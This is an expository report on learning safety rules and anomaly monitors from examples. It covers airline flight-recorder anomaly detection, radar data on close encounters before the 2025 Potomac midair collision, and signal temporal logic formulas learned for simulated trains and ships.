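# Learning Specifications of Safe Operation from Examples of Normal and Unsafe Behaviour

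## What a learned safety rule is and what the examples leave open

A specification is a precise statement of what a system may and may not do. Engineers use specifications to verify designs, judge test results and monitor systems in operation, but often they have only part of one, or none. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) describes writing specifications as tedious, error-prone and mostly manual, and as a major bottleneck for the mathematical checking of software and machines. Many systems without a full specification still keep detailed records of their behaviour. An airliner, for example, logs some 300 variables once a second. Specification mining is the attempt to recover the missing rules from such records. *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications* (Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues, 2022) defines it as inferring likely properties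 of a system from the observed behaviour of the system and its environment. The properties are only likely because any finite set of records fits many different rules.

### A speed limit learned from landings

An aircraft may run off the end of the runway if it approaches too fast, or stall if it approaches too slowly. Pilots therefore choose their approach speed relative to a reference speed, VREF, which depends on the aircraft's type and weight. The Flight Safety Foundation recommends a speed between VREF and VREF + 20 knots by the time the aircraft is 1,000 feet above the airport, or 500 feet in good visibility. Experts wrote that rule, but suppose they hadn't, and an airline had only a list of speeds in knots above VREF, each recorded three nautical miles from the runway, where an aircraft on a standard descent is about 1,000 feet up.

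A trace is the time-ordered record of one flight. In this small case, each trace is a single number. A normal example is a landing that counts as acceptable operation. An unsafe example is a real, simulated or constructed landing that broke a safety requirement, say by ending in the grass beyond the runway. A rule is a specification, or part of one, in a form a person can read, such as "no more than 15 knots above VREF at three miles". A monitor is a program that watches the running system and raises an alarm when a flight breaks the rule or when some risk score crosses a threshold. The same learned formula can both sort recorded runs into two classes and serve as a monitor, as in *Retrieval-Augmented Mining of Temporal Logic Specifications from Data* (2024).

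### Unusual flights and unsafe flights

An anomaly is behaviour that is rare or unlike the normal examples, whether or not it is dangerous. A go-around, in which the crew breaks off the landing, climbs away and tries again, is rare but usually harmless. *Semi-Markov Switching Vector Autoregressive Model-based Anomaly Detection in Aviation Systems* (2016) presents a method that scores flights by how far they depart from typical behaviour. Among 20,000 unlabelled flights there were 61 go-arounds, about three in a thousand, and 19 of them had scores in the top 100, more than any other type of event. An airline may want to know what prompted each one, but a crew should go around when an approach goes wrong, and a rule based on rarity alone would raise an alarm when they do.

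The method fits one model to all the flights and assumes that few of them are abnormal. When the researchers made half of a synthetic data set anomalous, the detector began to flag the normal flights instead. Milder versions of this problem occur in real flying.

If every flight that lands without incident counts as a normal example, nearly all flights with unstable approaches will be labelled normal. An approach is unstable when speed, flight path, descent rate or aircraft configuration is outside the limits at a set height. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and only about 3% of those end in a go-around. Most of the rest land without incident. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) warns that crews and organisations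 can mistake the lack of a bad outcome for evidence that the margin was acceptable. In the authority's data for 2024–2025, an adverse event, most often a hard landing or a tail strike, was 80 to 100 times more likely after such an approach.

A dangerous habit can be almost universal within a single crew. *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff Gulfstream Aerospace Corporation G-IV, N121JM*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), concerns a business jet whose crew tried to take off in May 2014 with the flight controls locked. All seven people aboard died. A complete check of the controls would have revealed the lock, but the pilots had skipped the complete check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs. The investigators called the oversight "habitual and not an anomaly". In a data set of that crew's flights, a takeoff with a complete check would have looked anomalous.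 Other crews had the habit too. Flying's *NBAA Reports on Bizav Flight Crew Non Compliance* covers a survey of about 144,000 business flights, nearly 18% of which had an incomplete check or none.

Labels can also be based on rarity rather than danger. Matthews's *Curated 4 Class Anomaly Detection Data Set* contains about 99,000 final approaches, sorted into one nominal class and three classes of anomaly. *Multiclass Flight Anomaly Detection Using Sensor Fusion Based on Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Juarez Garcia, Beres and colleagues, 2024) gives the threshold for the "high speed" class as two standard deviations above nominal. If speeds follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of flights exceed that threshold at any given moment, however safe the fleet is. Subject-matter experts helped with the labels, but a model that reproduces this one perfectly has still learned only which speeds are high for these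 flights, not which are too high to land safely. In the MIT thesis *Anomaly detection in airline routine operations using flight data recorder data*, an algorithm picks out unusual flights and domain experts then review them, adding knowledge of danger that the recordings lack.

### Three kinds of data

Often the learner has only normal examples. Serious accidents are rare, and Neider and Roy point out that in fields such as autonomous vehicles and medical devices, obtaining unsafe examples may be infeasible or may put people at risk. The learner must then find a rule that every normal example satisfies but that still excludes some behaviour. When the records have no labels, engineers commonly assume that most are normal and a few are bad. The unstable approaches above are a reason to be wary of that assumption.

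When a rule is learned from both normal and unsafe examples, the unsafe ones show what it must exclude and the normal ones keep it from excluding too much. *World2Rules* (2026) does this for airport runways, using incident and crash reports as the unsafe examples and routine traffic as the normal ones. It calls the violations "positive" examples, whereas Neider and Roy use "positive" for desirable behaviour, so this report uses "normal" and "unsafe" instead.

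A third source is safe demonstrations by someone pursuing a known goal. Suppose a crew's only aim is to land as quickly as possible, yet it flies the approach at VREF + 10 in an aircraft that can go much faster. If the crew is good at pursuing its aim, every faster approach must have broken some limit. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) uses this reasoning to get unsafe examples from safe demonstrations. The learner computes trajectories that achieve the goal better than the demonstrated one and obey all the known constraints, then infers that each of them violates the unknown constraint.

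This inference depends on a strong assumption about the crew's motives. If the crew also cares about fuel or brake wear, they may have chosen the slower speed to reduce them, and the inferred limit may not exist. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) loosens the assumption by estimating some unknown parameters of the cost function along with the constraint, but the general form of the cost function must still be right.

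### Thresholds that fit the same landings

Examples can leave much of a rule undecided. In an invented example, eight normal landings have speeds of 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 11 and 12 knots above VREF, and the learner may return any rule of the form "no more than *c* knots above VREF". Every *c* from 12 upwards fits these landings, including *c* = 500, a limit no aircraft will ever exceed.

With two unsafe landings added, at 24 and 31 knots, the threshold must be at least 12 knots and below 24. All four rules in the table classify the ten recorded landings correctly but classify some new ones differently.

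| Threshold *c* | Reason for choosing it | New landing at +14 | New landing at +19 | New landing at +22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | tightest that fits | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| 18 | midway between 12 and 24 | no alarm | alarm | alarm |
| 20 | the Flight Safety Foundation's upper limit | no alarm | no alarm | alarm |
| 23 | loosest whole number that fits | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm |

More data would help choose between the rules only if it fell in the gap. Another thousand normal landings between 0 and 10 knots would not rule out any of the four.

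Two things outside the data determine which rule the method returns. One is the hypothesis space, the set of all rules it can return. If the space contains only upper limits, a landing at 8 knots *below* VREF passes every rule, however close it is to a stall. Allowing a lower limit as well lets the method return the Foundation's own rule. If the space also includes arbitrary lists of speeds, it contains the rule "exactly 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 11 or 12 knots", which fits all ten landings but raises an alarm at 6 knots.

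The choice of what the rule measures is also part of the hypothesis space. Janakiraman (2017), in *Explaining Aviation Safety Incidents Using Deep Temporal Multiple Instance Learning*, started from a widely used operational rule that the airspeed at 1,000 feet must not exceed the target plus a tolerance. He then replaced the single reading with a stretch of one nautical mile on either side of that point, to ignore brief excesses due to wind or noisy data. A flight that briefly exceeds the limit because of a gust at exactly 1,000 feet breaks the original rule but satisfies the amended one. People wrote both versions, and a learning method given only the reading at 1,000 feet could not have found the second.

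The choice of rule also depends on a preference among the rules that fit the examples. Neider and Roy survey the learning of formulas in temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens always, eventually or until something else happens. A formula is consistent with the data when every normal trace satisfies it and every unsafe trace violates it. One can always build a consistent formula by recording where each normal trace first differs from each unsafe one. Like the list of speeds, such a formula is long and useless on new traces, so the standard task is to find the smallest consistent formula.

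With normal examples alone, a preference for small formulas leads to the rule "true", because it is the smallest formula that every normal trace satisfies. That rule permits everything, so methods for this setting also need a preference for strict rules. Bartocci and colleagues describe a preference for tight bounds, where a slight shift in the bound would make a recorded example violate it. For the eight landings, the tight bound is 12 knots.

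A tight rule also has a drawback, because it can set off false alarms. If the next normal landing comes from the same conditions as the first eight, it has a one-in-nine chance of being the fastest of the nine and setting off a false alarm. With 999 recorded landings, the chance drops to one in a thousand. Neither figure is evidence about whether 13 knots is dangerous. Somebody has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one unsafe landing, and whoever chooses the preference makes that decision, even without stating it.

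### Alarms when unsafe flights are rare

A monitor's recall is the share of unsafe cases that it flags, and its miss rate is one minus recall. Its false alarm rate is the share of normal cases that it flags. Its precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low.

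If 10 of 1,000,000 flights are unsafe, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate catches 9 of them and also flags about 10,000 normal flights. About one in 1,100 alarms is correct, so precision is 0.09% and F1 is about 0.002. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because the monitor classifies about 99% of flights correctly and a monitor that never raises an alarm classifies 99.999% correctly.

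Precision and F1 therefore depend heavily on the mix of cases in the test set. On a test set that is half unsafe and half normal, the same monitor would have a precision of 98.9% and an F1 score of 0.94. Balanced test sets are common, and Juarez Garcia and colleagues use one to limit the effect of unequal class sizes. Such a set is reasonable for comparing methods, but precision and F1 measured on it are poor guides to the workload in service. Recall and the false alarm rate still hold in service if the unsafe and the normal flights each resemble those in the test. Even then, a recall of 9 out of 10 is an imprecise estimate, with an exact 95% confidence interval from about 55% to nearly 100%.

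Whether 10,000 false alarms are too many depends on who receives them. Janakiraman describes an airline with about 1,000 flights a day whose existing rules flag about 900 incidents. These are not all equally concerning, and there are already too many to analyse one by one. One extra alarm per hundred flights would add little to that workload. In a cockpit, pilots must respond to each alarm within seconds, and the same rate of extra alarms could lead them to ignore the monitor.

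### Four meanings of "unseen"

Researchers often test a monitor on "unseen" data, a word that covers situations of very different difficulty.

The mildest departure from the examples is a new case of a known kind, such as a landing at 26 knots above VREF when the data held unsafe landings at 24 and 31. Ordinary hold-out tests measure how well a learned rule classifies such cases. Juarez Garcia and colleagues use five-fold cross-validation, which divides the flights into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, repeating until each part has been used for testing. Every test flight comes from the same collection as the training flights and belongs to one of the same four classes.

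A learned rule can miss a new kind of hazard. For example, no threshold on landing speed will catch a crew that takes off with locked controls, because the hypothesis space contains no predicate (a yes-or-no property from which rules are built) about the controls. A detector of unusual behaviour might still catch the hazard if the recorded variables reflect it and it is not already routine.

A monitor may also be used at a new site or with a new person. The Flight Safety Foundation's criteria limit the rate of descent to 1,000 feet per minute, with a separate provision for approaches that require more. A monitor that learned its limit at airports with ordinary approaches would raise an alarm on every correct landing at an airport with a steep one. Pilots' habits also differ, so one airline's normal examples may not represent another's well. A difference between the conditions that produced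 the data and those in which the monitor runs is called a distribution shift.

The shift is more fundamental when the system itself has different dynamics, as with another type of aircraft. Suppose an airline learns an airspeed cap of 150 knots on aircraft whose VREF is 135. The cap is 15 knots above VREF for those aircraft but only 5 above it for a type whose VREF is 145, so normal landings start to exceed it. Stating the rule relative to VREF removes this error, but only because engineers already know how a safe speed depends on type and weight. Janakiraman used only two similar Airbus models, the A319 and A320, to exclude such variation. *Semi-Markov Switching Vector Autoregressive Model-based Anomaly Detection in Aviation Systems* likewise uses real flights of one fleet and aircraft type into a single airport. Limiting the data this way makes the patterns easier to find but leaves open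 how well either method would work on a different aircraft.

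## Abnormal flights in airline recorder data

Airlines download the recordings of routine flights and check them by computer. *A Survey of Flight Anomaly Detection Methods*, by Igenewari, Skaf and Jennions, describes exceedance detection as the standard check across the industry. Experts set limits on a few variables, and the software lists every flight that crosses one. *Data-Driven Safety*, by the NASA researchers Oza and Stephens (2021), gives the example of excessive speed at 1,000 feet on approach. If an airline adopts the Flight Safety Foundation's upper limit of VREF + 20 knots, the software lists a flight at VREF + 21 knots but not one at VREF + 19.

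Anyone can read such a limit and dispute it, but the software can look only for hazards that somebody has already thought of. Matthews, Das and colleagues write in *Discovering Anomalous Aviation Safety Events using Scalable Data Mining Algorithms* that airlines check only the portions of a flight that experts have prescribed. A crew can also keep speed, pitch and thrust each within its limit while combining them in a way no other crew does. Oza and Stephens point out that a limit may have been ideal when experts set it but no longer suit current operations.

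### NASA's multiple-kernel method

To find hazards nobody had named, Matthews and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center used the recorded flights themselves to define what was normal. Each recording is a table with one row per second, typically 5,000 to 6,000 rows, and about 350 columns. Some columns hold continuous readings, such as airspeed and pitch, and others hold discrete states, such as whether the landing gear is down or which autopilot mode is on. Comparing flights on both at once is awkward because there is no obvious way to weigh a ten-knot difference in airspeed against a switch pressed out of order.

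Their method, multiple-kernel anomaly detection (MKAD), first turns everything into sequences of symbols. Whenever a switch goes on or off, the software writes a symbol for that change, and it keeps the symbols in order. It cuts the continuous readings into time windows and replaces each window with a symbol for a band of values. A kernel, a function that measures how similar two flights are, then compares the sequences. The one used here relies on the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of symbols that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed:

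similarity(X, Y) = |LCS(X, Y)| / √(|X| × |Y|)

The bars stand for the number of symbols. In one real descent from the study, the crew's sequence was A B C B C B C D B Z, where A, B, C and D are the autopilot modes Open Descent, Altitude, Vertical Speed and Glide Slope, and Z is switching the autopilot off. If an ordinary descent runs A C D Z, all four of its symbols appear in the crew's sequence in the same order, so the similarity is 4/√(10 × 4), or about 0.63. Two identical descents score 1. The repeated switching between modes lowers the score even though no single mode is unusual.

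For any two flights x and y, MKAD computes one similarity for the switches and another for the continuous readings. K(x, y) is the weighted average of the two, normally with equal weights.

The last step uses a one-class support vector machine to fit a boundary around most of the flights. With ℓ flights, the algorithm chooses a weight αᵢ for each flight *i* to minimise ½ Σ αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs. The weights must add up to 1, and none may exceed 1/(νℓ), where ν is a number between 0 and 1 that the user picks. The sum is smallest when flights with little in common get most of the weight, so the weighted flights tend to lie at the edge of the data or beyond it. A flight *z* is an outlier if its score, Σ αᵢK(z, xᵢ) − ρ, is negative. This score is the flight's weighted similarity to those edge flights minus a cutoff ρ from the same fit.

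With 1,000 flights and ν = 0.01, no weight can exceed 0.1, so at least ten flights must have nonzero weight, and at most ten can fall outside the boundary. This limit is the same however safely the flights were flown, so the output is more useful as a ranking than as a count of dangerous flights.

Among 439 departures from one airport, the flight ranked 11th began to lose speed about 30 seconds after takeoff because the crew had held the nose too high for too long. The aircraft slowed to 12 knots above its estimated stall speed before it recovered. Among 19,243 landings at one airport, the descent with the unusual sequence of autopilot modes ranked 13th. The pilot kept selecting Altitude mode, but the flight computer kept reverting to Vertical Speed because the aircraft was still too far from the selected altitude. The pilot eventually disconnected the autopilot and flew by hand. The experts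 thought this was probably mode confusion, in which a crew loses track of what the automation is doing.

A hand-set limit could have caught the first of these flights, since Oza and Stephens list a drop in airspeed during takeoff among the conditions that exceedances describe. The second flight is a better example of what limits miss, because the sign of trouble was the order of the switching rather than the size of any reading.

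MKAD has the opposite weakness. Igenewari and colleagues cite a test in which it detected an autopilot-mode anomaly during an automatic landing but missed a high-speed approach, which a simple speed limit is meant to catch. They also warn that MKAD may mistake a second normal way of flying for an anomaly.

### MIT's clusters of normal flights

The MIT thesis *Anomaly detection in airline routine operations using flight data recorder data* allows for several normal patterns from the start. Its method, ClusterAD, has two versions. ClusterAD-Flight lines the flights up at a common point, such as touchdown, and samples every variable at the same points before it. It then joins each flight's samples into one vector. Fifty variables sampled at 60 points would give 3,000 numbers, so each flight would be a point in a 3,000-dimensional space. Many of those numbers rise and fall together, so the algorithm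 compresses them into fewer combinations that keep most of the variation.

It then groups the flights by density. The user sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. A flight with at least that many others within the radius is a core flight, and core flights within the radius of each other join the same cluster. A flight that is neither a core flight nor within the radius of one is an outlier.

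Analysts don't have to specify the number of normal patterns in advance, so two common ways of flying the same approach can each form a cluster. A dangerous habit, such as the business-jet crew's skipped control checks, can also form one.

Igenewari and colleagues note that the results are sensitive to the settings. They also object to the use of straight-line distance between vectors, which treats the position of a switch as a quantity. The other version, ClusterAD-Data Sample, clusters single moments instead of whole flights, so it can show when a flight's behaviour stopped being typical.

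The thesis compares both versions with exceedance detection and MKAD on 25,519 Airbus A320 flights. It also reports a trial of the whole process, including review by domain experts, on 10,528 A320 flights. Both versions found operationally significant anomalies that the existing methods could not detect. The work needed for each find depends on how many harmless flights the experts have to examine.

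### How an odd flight becomes a safety finding

In the NASA study, ten flights ranked above the one that lost speed after takeoff, and they stood out for reasons such as low airspeed, strong wind or an uncommon departure direction. The twelve flights ranked above the mode-confusion flight used legitimate autopilot modes that crews rarely select. A third find came from iOrca, an algorithm that compares each second of flight with its nearest neighbours in the data. It gave a rank of 22 out of 2,800 to an approach with a 26-degree bank below 500 feet, after which the crew stabilised the aircraft and landed safely.

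Matthews and colleagues chose these three examples because both the experts and the airline found them compelling. They don't report how many of the flagged flights the experts judged significant, so precision can't be calculated from the ranks. The ranks show that the list is ordered by how statistically unusual the flights are, with dangerous flights appearing some way down.

Four experts reviewed the anomalies, including a retired airline captain with over 35 years on large Boeing aircraft and a cockpit automation researcher who is also a flight instructor. So that they didn't have to review hundreds of similar cases, the software grouped the anomalies by the variables that had contributed most and showed a few from each group. If the crew filed a written report, it may explain why something happened, which the recorder data don't show.

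Strong wind and a near-stall can receive similar scores, but an expert can tell them apart by knowing what each could lead to. The researchers considered evaluating their algorithms against the airline's existing exceedances instead, but decided against it because tuning on those would only make the algorithms better at finding what the airline already finds.

A confirmed finding describes only one flight, so an airline also needs to know how often the same thing happens. The researchers compared the altitude and airspeed traces of the flight that had lost speed with those of 9,543 flights at an airport known for unusual takeoff procedures. They found 4, 17 or 69 matches, depending on how close a match they required, and the experts had not yet validated them. Turning the finding into a new exceedance involves a similar choice about how close a match to require. For the mode confusion, a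 search of all the landings found one nearly identical flight and twelve that shared part of the pattern.

Software can also learn from experts' verdicts. Oza and Stephens describe a two-stage system in which an anomaly detector passes its outliers to a classifier, which sorts them into real problems and false alarms. The classifier learns from expert labels. Because experts' time is expensive, the system uses active learning, requesting labels only for the flights whose labels would improve the classifier most. Flights that the detector marks as normal never reach the classifier, so the labels can't recover a hazard missed at the first stage. But they may let an airline use a more sensitive detector, since the classifier can discard many of the extra false alarms. This matters when unsafe flights are so rare that false alarms far outnumber real problems.

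The same team wants to learn earlier warnings of known hazards. For excessive speed at 1,000 feet, the warning might be a speed at the top of the descent above which the later violation becomes unacceptably likely. A pilot could read this learned rule, but someone would still have to decide what probability is unacceptable. TempAD, which the next section covers, aims to produce readable rules about landing approaches by learning temporal-logic formulas.

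### Close encounters near Washington before 2025

Methods based on recorder data usually analyse one aircraft at a time, but a collision depends on the distance between two. Radar tracks show that distance. After an accident at one airport, investigators used radar tracks in 2025 and 2026 to examine the traffic around it in detail.

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank with a ceiling of 200 feet. The jet was landing on runway 33, whose approach crosses the river. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) calculates that a helicopter at 200 feet above the east bank would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path, or less if it strayed towards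 the middle of the river.

Several organisations already held records of close encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the most. ASIAS, a national data-sharing programme that the FAA supports and most large airlines contribute data to, also had many.

| Record | Period | Encounters between airplanes and helicopters | Who could see it |
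|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports by pilots | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 close calls, among 16,116 reports | airlines, ASIAS |
| Mandatory reports by controllers | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 close calls, among 172,518 reports | FAA, ASIAS |
| Collision-avoidance commands in airline recorders | 2021 to 2024 | 78 | airlines, ASIAS |
| Radar distances for commercial flights | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically, of which 85 within 1,500 feet and 200 feet vertically | FAA, ASIAS |
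| Radar distances for helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 within 1,000 feet, of which 348 within 500 feet | FAA |

The radar counts improve on the other records because they don't depend on anyone choosing to file a report and they cover the last few hundred feet before landing. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that orders the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close, but the system withholds these orders below 900 feet during a descent to avoid nuisance alarms. The jet's crew heard "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision but got no order to manoeuvre.

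This gap also made the airport look safer than it was. From February 2020 to February 2025, pilots near it received 13.9 such orders per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, which ranked it 114th of 257 airports. ASIAS analysts had noticed some risk near two bridges further out, but they could not see the orders the system had withheld closer in. A milder traffic alert sounds at lower heights, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record it.

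The radar distances had no such gap, yet neither the FAA nor ASIAS routinely used them to track close encounters. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, reports the board's explanation that there was no standard measure of when two aircraft are "too close", so nobody could compare airports or follow a trend. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, reports that even after the accident, successive estimates of the number of close encounters conflicted.

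The FAA had software that ranked encounters by risk and sent the worst to human reviewers. Between June 2022 and May 2025, the reviewers received 874 encounters from the area around the airport and classified none as a near mid-air collision, although pilots and controllers reported close calls during the same period. Homendy explains that the reviews were subjective and focused largely on whether anyone had broken a regulation. Near this airport, helicopter pilots routinely told controllers that they could see an airplane and would keep clear of it, and controllers approved, so an encounter could be very close and still comply with the rules. Expert reviewers can identify which anomalies are safety problems only if they assess how dangerous each one was.

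Controllers also had an automatic conflict alert, which activated before the collision. It had been audible in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions in the preceding half hour. Homendy cites research in which 81–87% of alerts were nuisance alerts, and warns that so many can make controllers less responsive to critical ones.

Other organisations saw much less. The airline, PSA, reviewed its pilots' reports and its collision-avoidance data but had no access to the radar distances. The Army did not take part in ASIAS, had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data, and had no near-miss reports from the area. Many helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft had set off collision-avoidance orders in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out.

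An ordinary exceedance check would have revealed part of the problem. In the 13 months before the accident, 260 of the 523 helicopter flights on the stretch of Route 4 that includes the collision site went above the ceiling at least once. Homendy thinks Army safety staff would probably have noticed this if they had been analysing such data. A detector that learned what was normal from those same flights might well have missed it, because about half of them broke the limit. The ceiling was also a poor safeguard, because a helicopter that stayed below it could still pass within 75 feet of a landing jet.

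Some of this is clearer in hindsight, since analysts chose the distances used in the radar counts after the collision. The counts also don't show which encounters involved approved visual separation. The 85 closest encounters may or may not be a lot for such a busy airport.

In 2013, a military helicopter and a regional jet had a near miss in the same vicinity as the later collision. A working group of tower controllers then proposed, without having the counts, that the part of Route 4 beside the airport be moved or eliminated. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled getting little explanation of why the FAA did not adopt it. The group also asked for warnings of "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying that the term applied to ground movement and fell outside the chart's specification. FAA rules required an annual review of the chart, but the agency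 could not produce a record of one. The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists the placement of the route, the failure to review routes and available data regularly, and the failure to act on recommendations.

The FAA changed the rule within weeks of the accident. In March 2025 it removed the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts, and it later decided to remove the whole route. It has since used radar distances to look for similar conflicts at other airports. The NTSB has asked the FAA to adopt an objective definition of a close encounter and to publish a database of such encounters. In November 2026 a National Academies report warned of continuing safety risks at the airport and called for stronger oversight and a full assessment of the airport's capacity (Ryan, 2026, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*).

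## Temporal-logic rules for trains, ships and landing approaches

Detectors such as MKAD give each flight a score but no limit that a pilot could read and dispute. Basora, Olive and Dubot write in *Recent Advances in Anomaly Detection Methods applied to Aviation* that domain experts dislike such black-box models and eventually reject them. As an alternative, they point to methods that learn formulas in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for stating requirements on quantities that change over time. Later sections cover STL for road driving and insulin delivery.

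### Time windows and margins

An STL formula starts from predicates that compare a measured quantity with a number, such as "speed is below 50". It can join them with "and", "or" and "not", and it has operators for time. "Always", written G for "globally", requires something to hold at every moment in a window. "Eventually", written F for "finally", requires it to hold at least once in the window. So G[0,60](speed < 50) means that the speed stays below 50 throughout the first 60 seconds, and F[0,60](speed < 50) means that it is below 50 at some moment in that time. Operators can be nested. F[0,100](G[0,30](speed < 50)) requires a 30-second stretch below 50 that begins within the first 100 seconds.

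A trace either satisfies a formula or violates it, but a learning algorithm also needs to know by how much. Robustness is the signed margin by which a trace satisfies a formula. It is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if the trace violates it. For the predicate "speed is below 50", the margin at each moment is 50 minus the speed. The other cases follow from simple rules:

- "A and B" takes the smaller of the two margins, and "A or B" the larger.
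- "Always A" takes the smallest margin of A in the window.
- "Eventually A" takes the largest margin of A in the window.

Suppose the speed readings are 48, 45 and 52. Their margins against a limit of 50 are 2, 5 and −2. The robustness of "speed always below 50" is the smallest margin, −2, and the robustness of "speed eventually below 50" is the largest, 5. For the "always" rule to hold, the limit would have to be at least 2 higher or the fastest reading at least 2 lower.

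Margins in different units are hard to compare. If a formula covers speed in metres per second and height in feet, a shortfall of 2 in one may matter far more than a shortfall of 50 in the other, yet the rule for "and" takes the smaller margin. Engineers can rescale the variables, but the scale they choose affects which formula the algorithm learns.

### Learning the structure and the numbers together

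Most earlier methods needed an engineer to supply the structure of the formula, such as "the speed settles below *v* within *τ* seconds", and fitted only *v* and *τ*. These methods can't find a kind of rule that the engineer hasn't thought of. In *Temporal Logics for Learning and Detection of Anomalous Behavior*, Kong, Jones and Belta therefore learn the structure as well. They search a restricted part of STL in which every formula has an outer "eventually" that contains "always" and "eventually" statements joined by "and" or "or". Each of these statements compares one variable with one threshold.

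The supervised version learns from traces labelled normal or anomalous. The search begins with the shortest formulas. There are four for each variable, because the operator can be "always" or "eventually" and the comparison can be "below" or "at least". For a ship with coordinates *x* and *y*, that makes eight candidates, each with blanks for the threshold and the ends of the time window.

The algorithm then fills in the blanks by simulated annealing, a random search that accepts some changes for the worse early on, so that it doesn't get stuck, and fewer later. It looks for the numbers that minimise

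average of max(0, ε − p × r) + λ × length

Here *r* is the robustness of a trace, *p* is 1 for a normal trace and −1 for an anomalous one, and ε is a small positive number. The length is the number of predicates in the formula, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises it. The earlier readings of 48, 45 and 52 violate the formula "speed always below 50" by 2. If the trace is anomalous, its contribution to the average is zero, because the formula correctly rejects it by that margin. If the trace is normal, its contribution is 2 + ε, which would fall to zero if the limit were raised to 53.

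The search stops if a candidate misclassifies few enough traces. Otherwise the algorithm discards the worst candidates and joins each of the rest to another short formula that performed well. Joining with "and" makes a formula stricter, which helps if it misses too many anomalies, while joining with "or" makes it more permissive, which helps if it raises too many false alarms. (Kong and colleagues' description of this step reverses the two cases, but their online algorithm has them right.) The algorithm then fits the numbers in the longer formulas, and the cycle repeats until a formula is good enough or reaches a maximum length.

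Often nobody has labelled the traces. Jones, Kong and Belta, in *Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, keep the same search over structures but change what it minimises:

d + (1/νN) × (sum of shortfalls) − ε

*N* is the number of traces. The shortfall of a trace is how far its robustness falls below ε/2, so ε now measures the gap between the traces that the formula accepts and those it rejects. The term *d* penalises permissive formulas, such as those with a high upper limit, and ν is the largest share of traces that the user thinks could be attacks. The search looks for a strict formula that nearly all the traces satisfy by a wide margin. It excludes a trace if doing so allows a large enough improvement elsewhere.

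This works only if attacks are rare and look different from normal operation, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. The penalty *d* also favours time windows that start early, because a monitor based on such a formula can raise its alarm sooner. This preference affects which formula the search returns, although it is unrelated to which behaviour is normal.

### Train brakes

Jones and colleagues tested the unsupervised version on a simulated train with three cars, each with its own brake. The brakes engage after a random delay when the speed exceeds 28.5 metres per second and release after another delay when it falls below 20. An attacker can disable them. The data consisted of 50 unlabelled traces, of which 43 were normal and 7 came from attacks that disabled all three brakes. The algorithm returned

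F[0,100)(F[10,69)(speed < 24.9) and F[13.9,44.2)(speed > 17.66))

In words, the rule holds if there is a moment in the first 100 seconds from which the speed drops below 24.9 at some point between 10 and 69 seconds later, and exceeds 17.66 at some point between 13.9 and 44.2 seconds later. This describes a train whose speed falls and rises as the brakes engage and release. With the brakes disabled, the speed stayed high.

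The formula separated all 50 traces correctly, but the algorithm had learned from those same traces. The formula is also a weak safety rule. A train that slowed normally once, then lost its brakes and accelerated without limit, would still satisfy it, because "eventually" requires the condition to hold only once. "Speed always below 30" would be closer to what a railway needs, but the data contained no train that lost its brakes late, so it gave the algorithm no basis for choosing that rule.

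Jones and colleagues did use separate test data for a simpler system, in which a single quantity grows slowly in normal operation and shrinks under attack. They learned a formula from 100 traces and tested it on another 100, of which 7 were attacks. The only error was a missed attack, so the error rate was 1% but recall was 6 out of 7. The missed trace had a robustness of 0.0018, so it only just satisfied the formula. A monitor that reported robustness as well as the result could have flagged that trace for a closer look.

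### Suspicious ships

For the supervised version, Kong and colleagues simulated ships approaching a harbour. A normal ship passes between a peninsula and an island and heads straight for the port. One kind of suspicious ship first veers towards the island, as if to pick up people for trafficking. Another approaches a ferry, loiters and returns to the open sea, as if it had planted a bomb. From 50 normal and 50 suspicious traces, the algorithm took about 22 minutes to learn

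F[0,320)(G[28,227)(y > 21.73) and G[308,313)(x < 34.51))

The condition on *y* keeps the ship away from the island, and the condition on *x* requires it to have reached the port side of the map by a later time. The error rate was 9.5%. Kong and colleagues don't say which traces they used to measure it, but they can't have been the 100 training traces, because the error rate on 100 traces would be a whole percentage.

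They also built an online version that adjusts its formulas as labelled traces arrive one at a time. After 2,000 draws from a set of 2,000 traces, half of them suspicious, it reached an error rate of 8.85% on that set in about 11 minutes. In real harbours, far fewer than half of ships are suspicious, so precision could be much lower.

### Decision trees and genetic search

These simulated ships became a shared test for later methods. In *A Decision Tree Approach to Data Classification using Signal Temporal Logic*, Bombara, Vasile and colleagues point out two weaknesses of the earlier search: longer formulas have more numbers to fit at once, and moving to a stricter or more permissive formula doesn't guarantee fewer errors.

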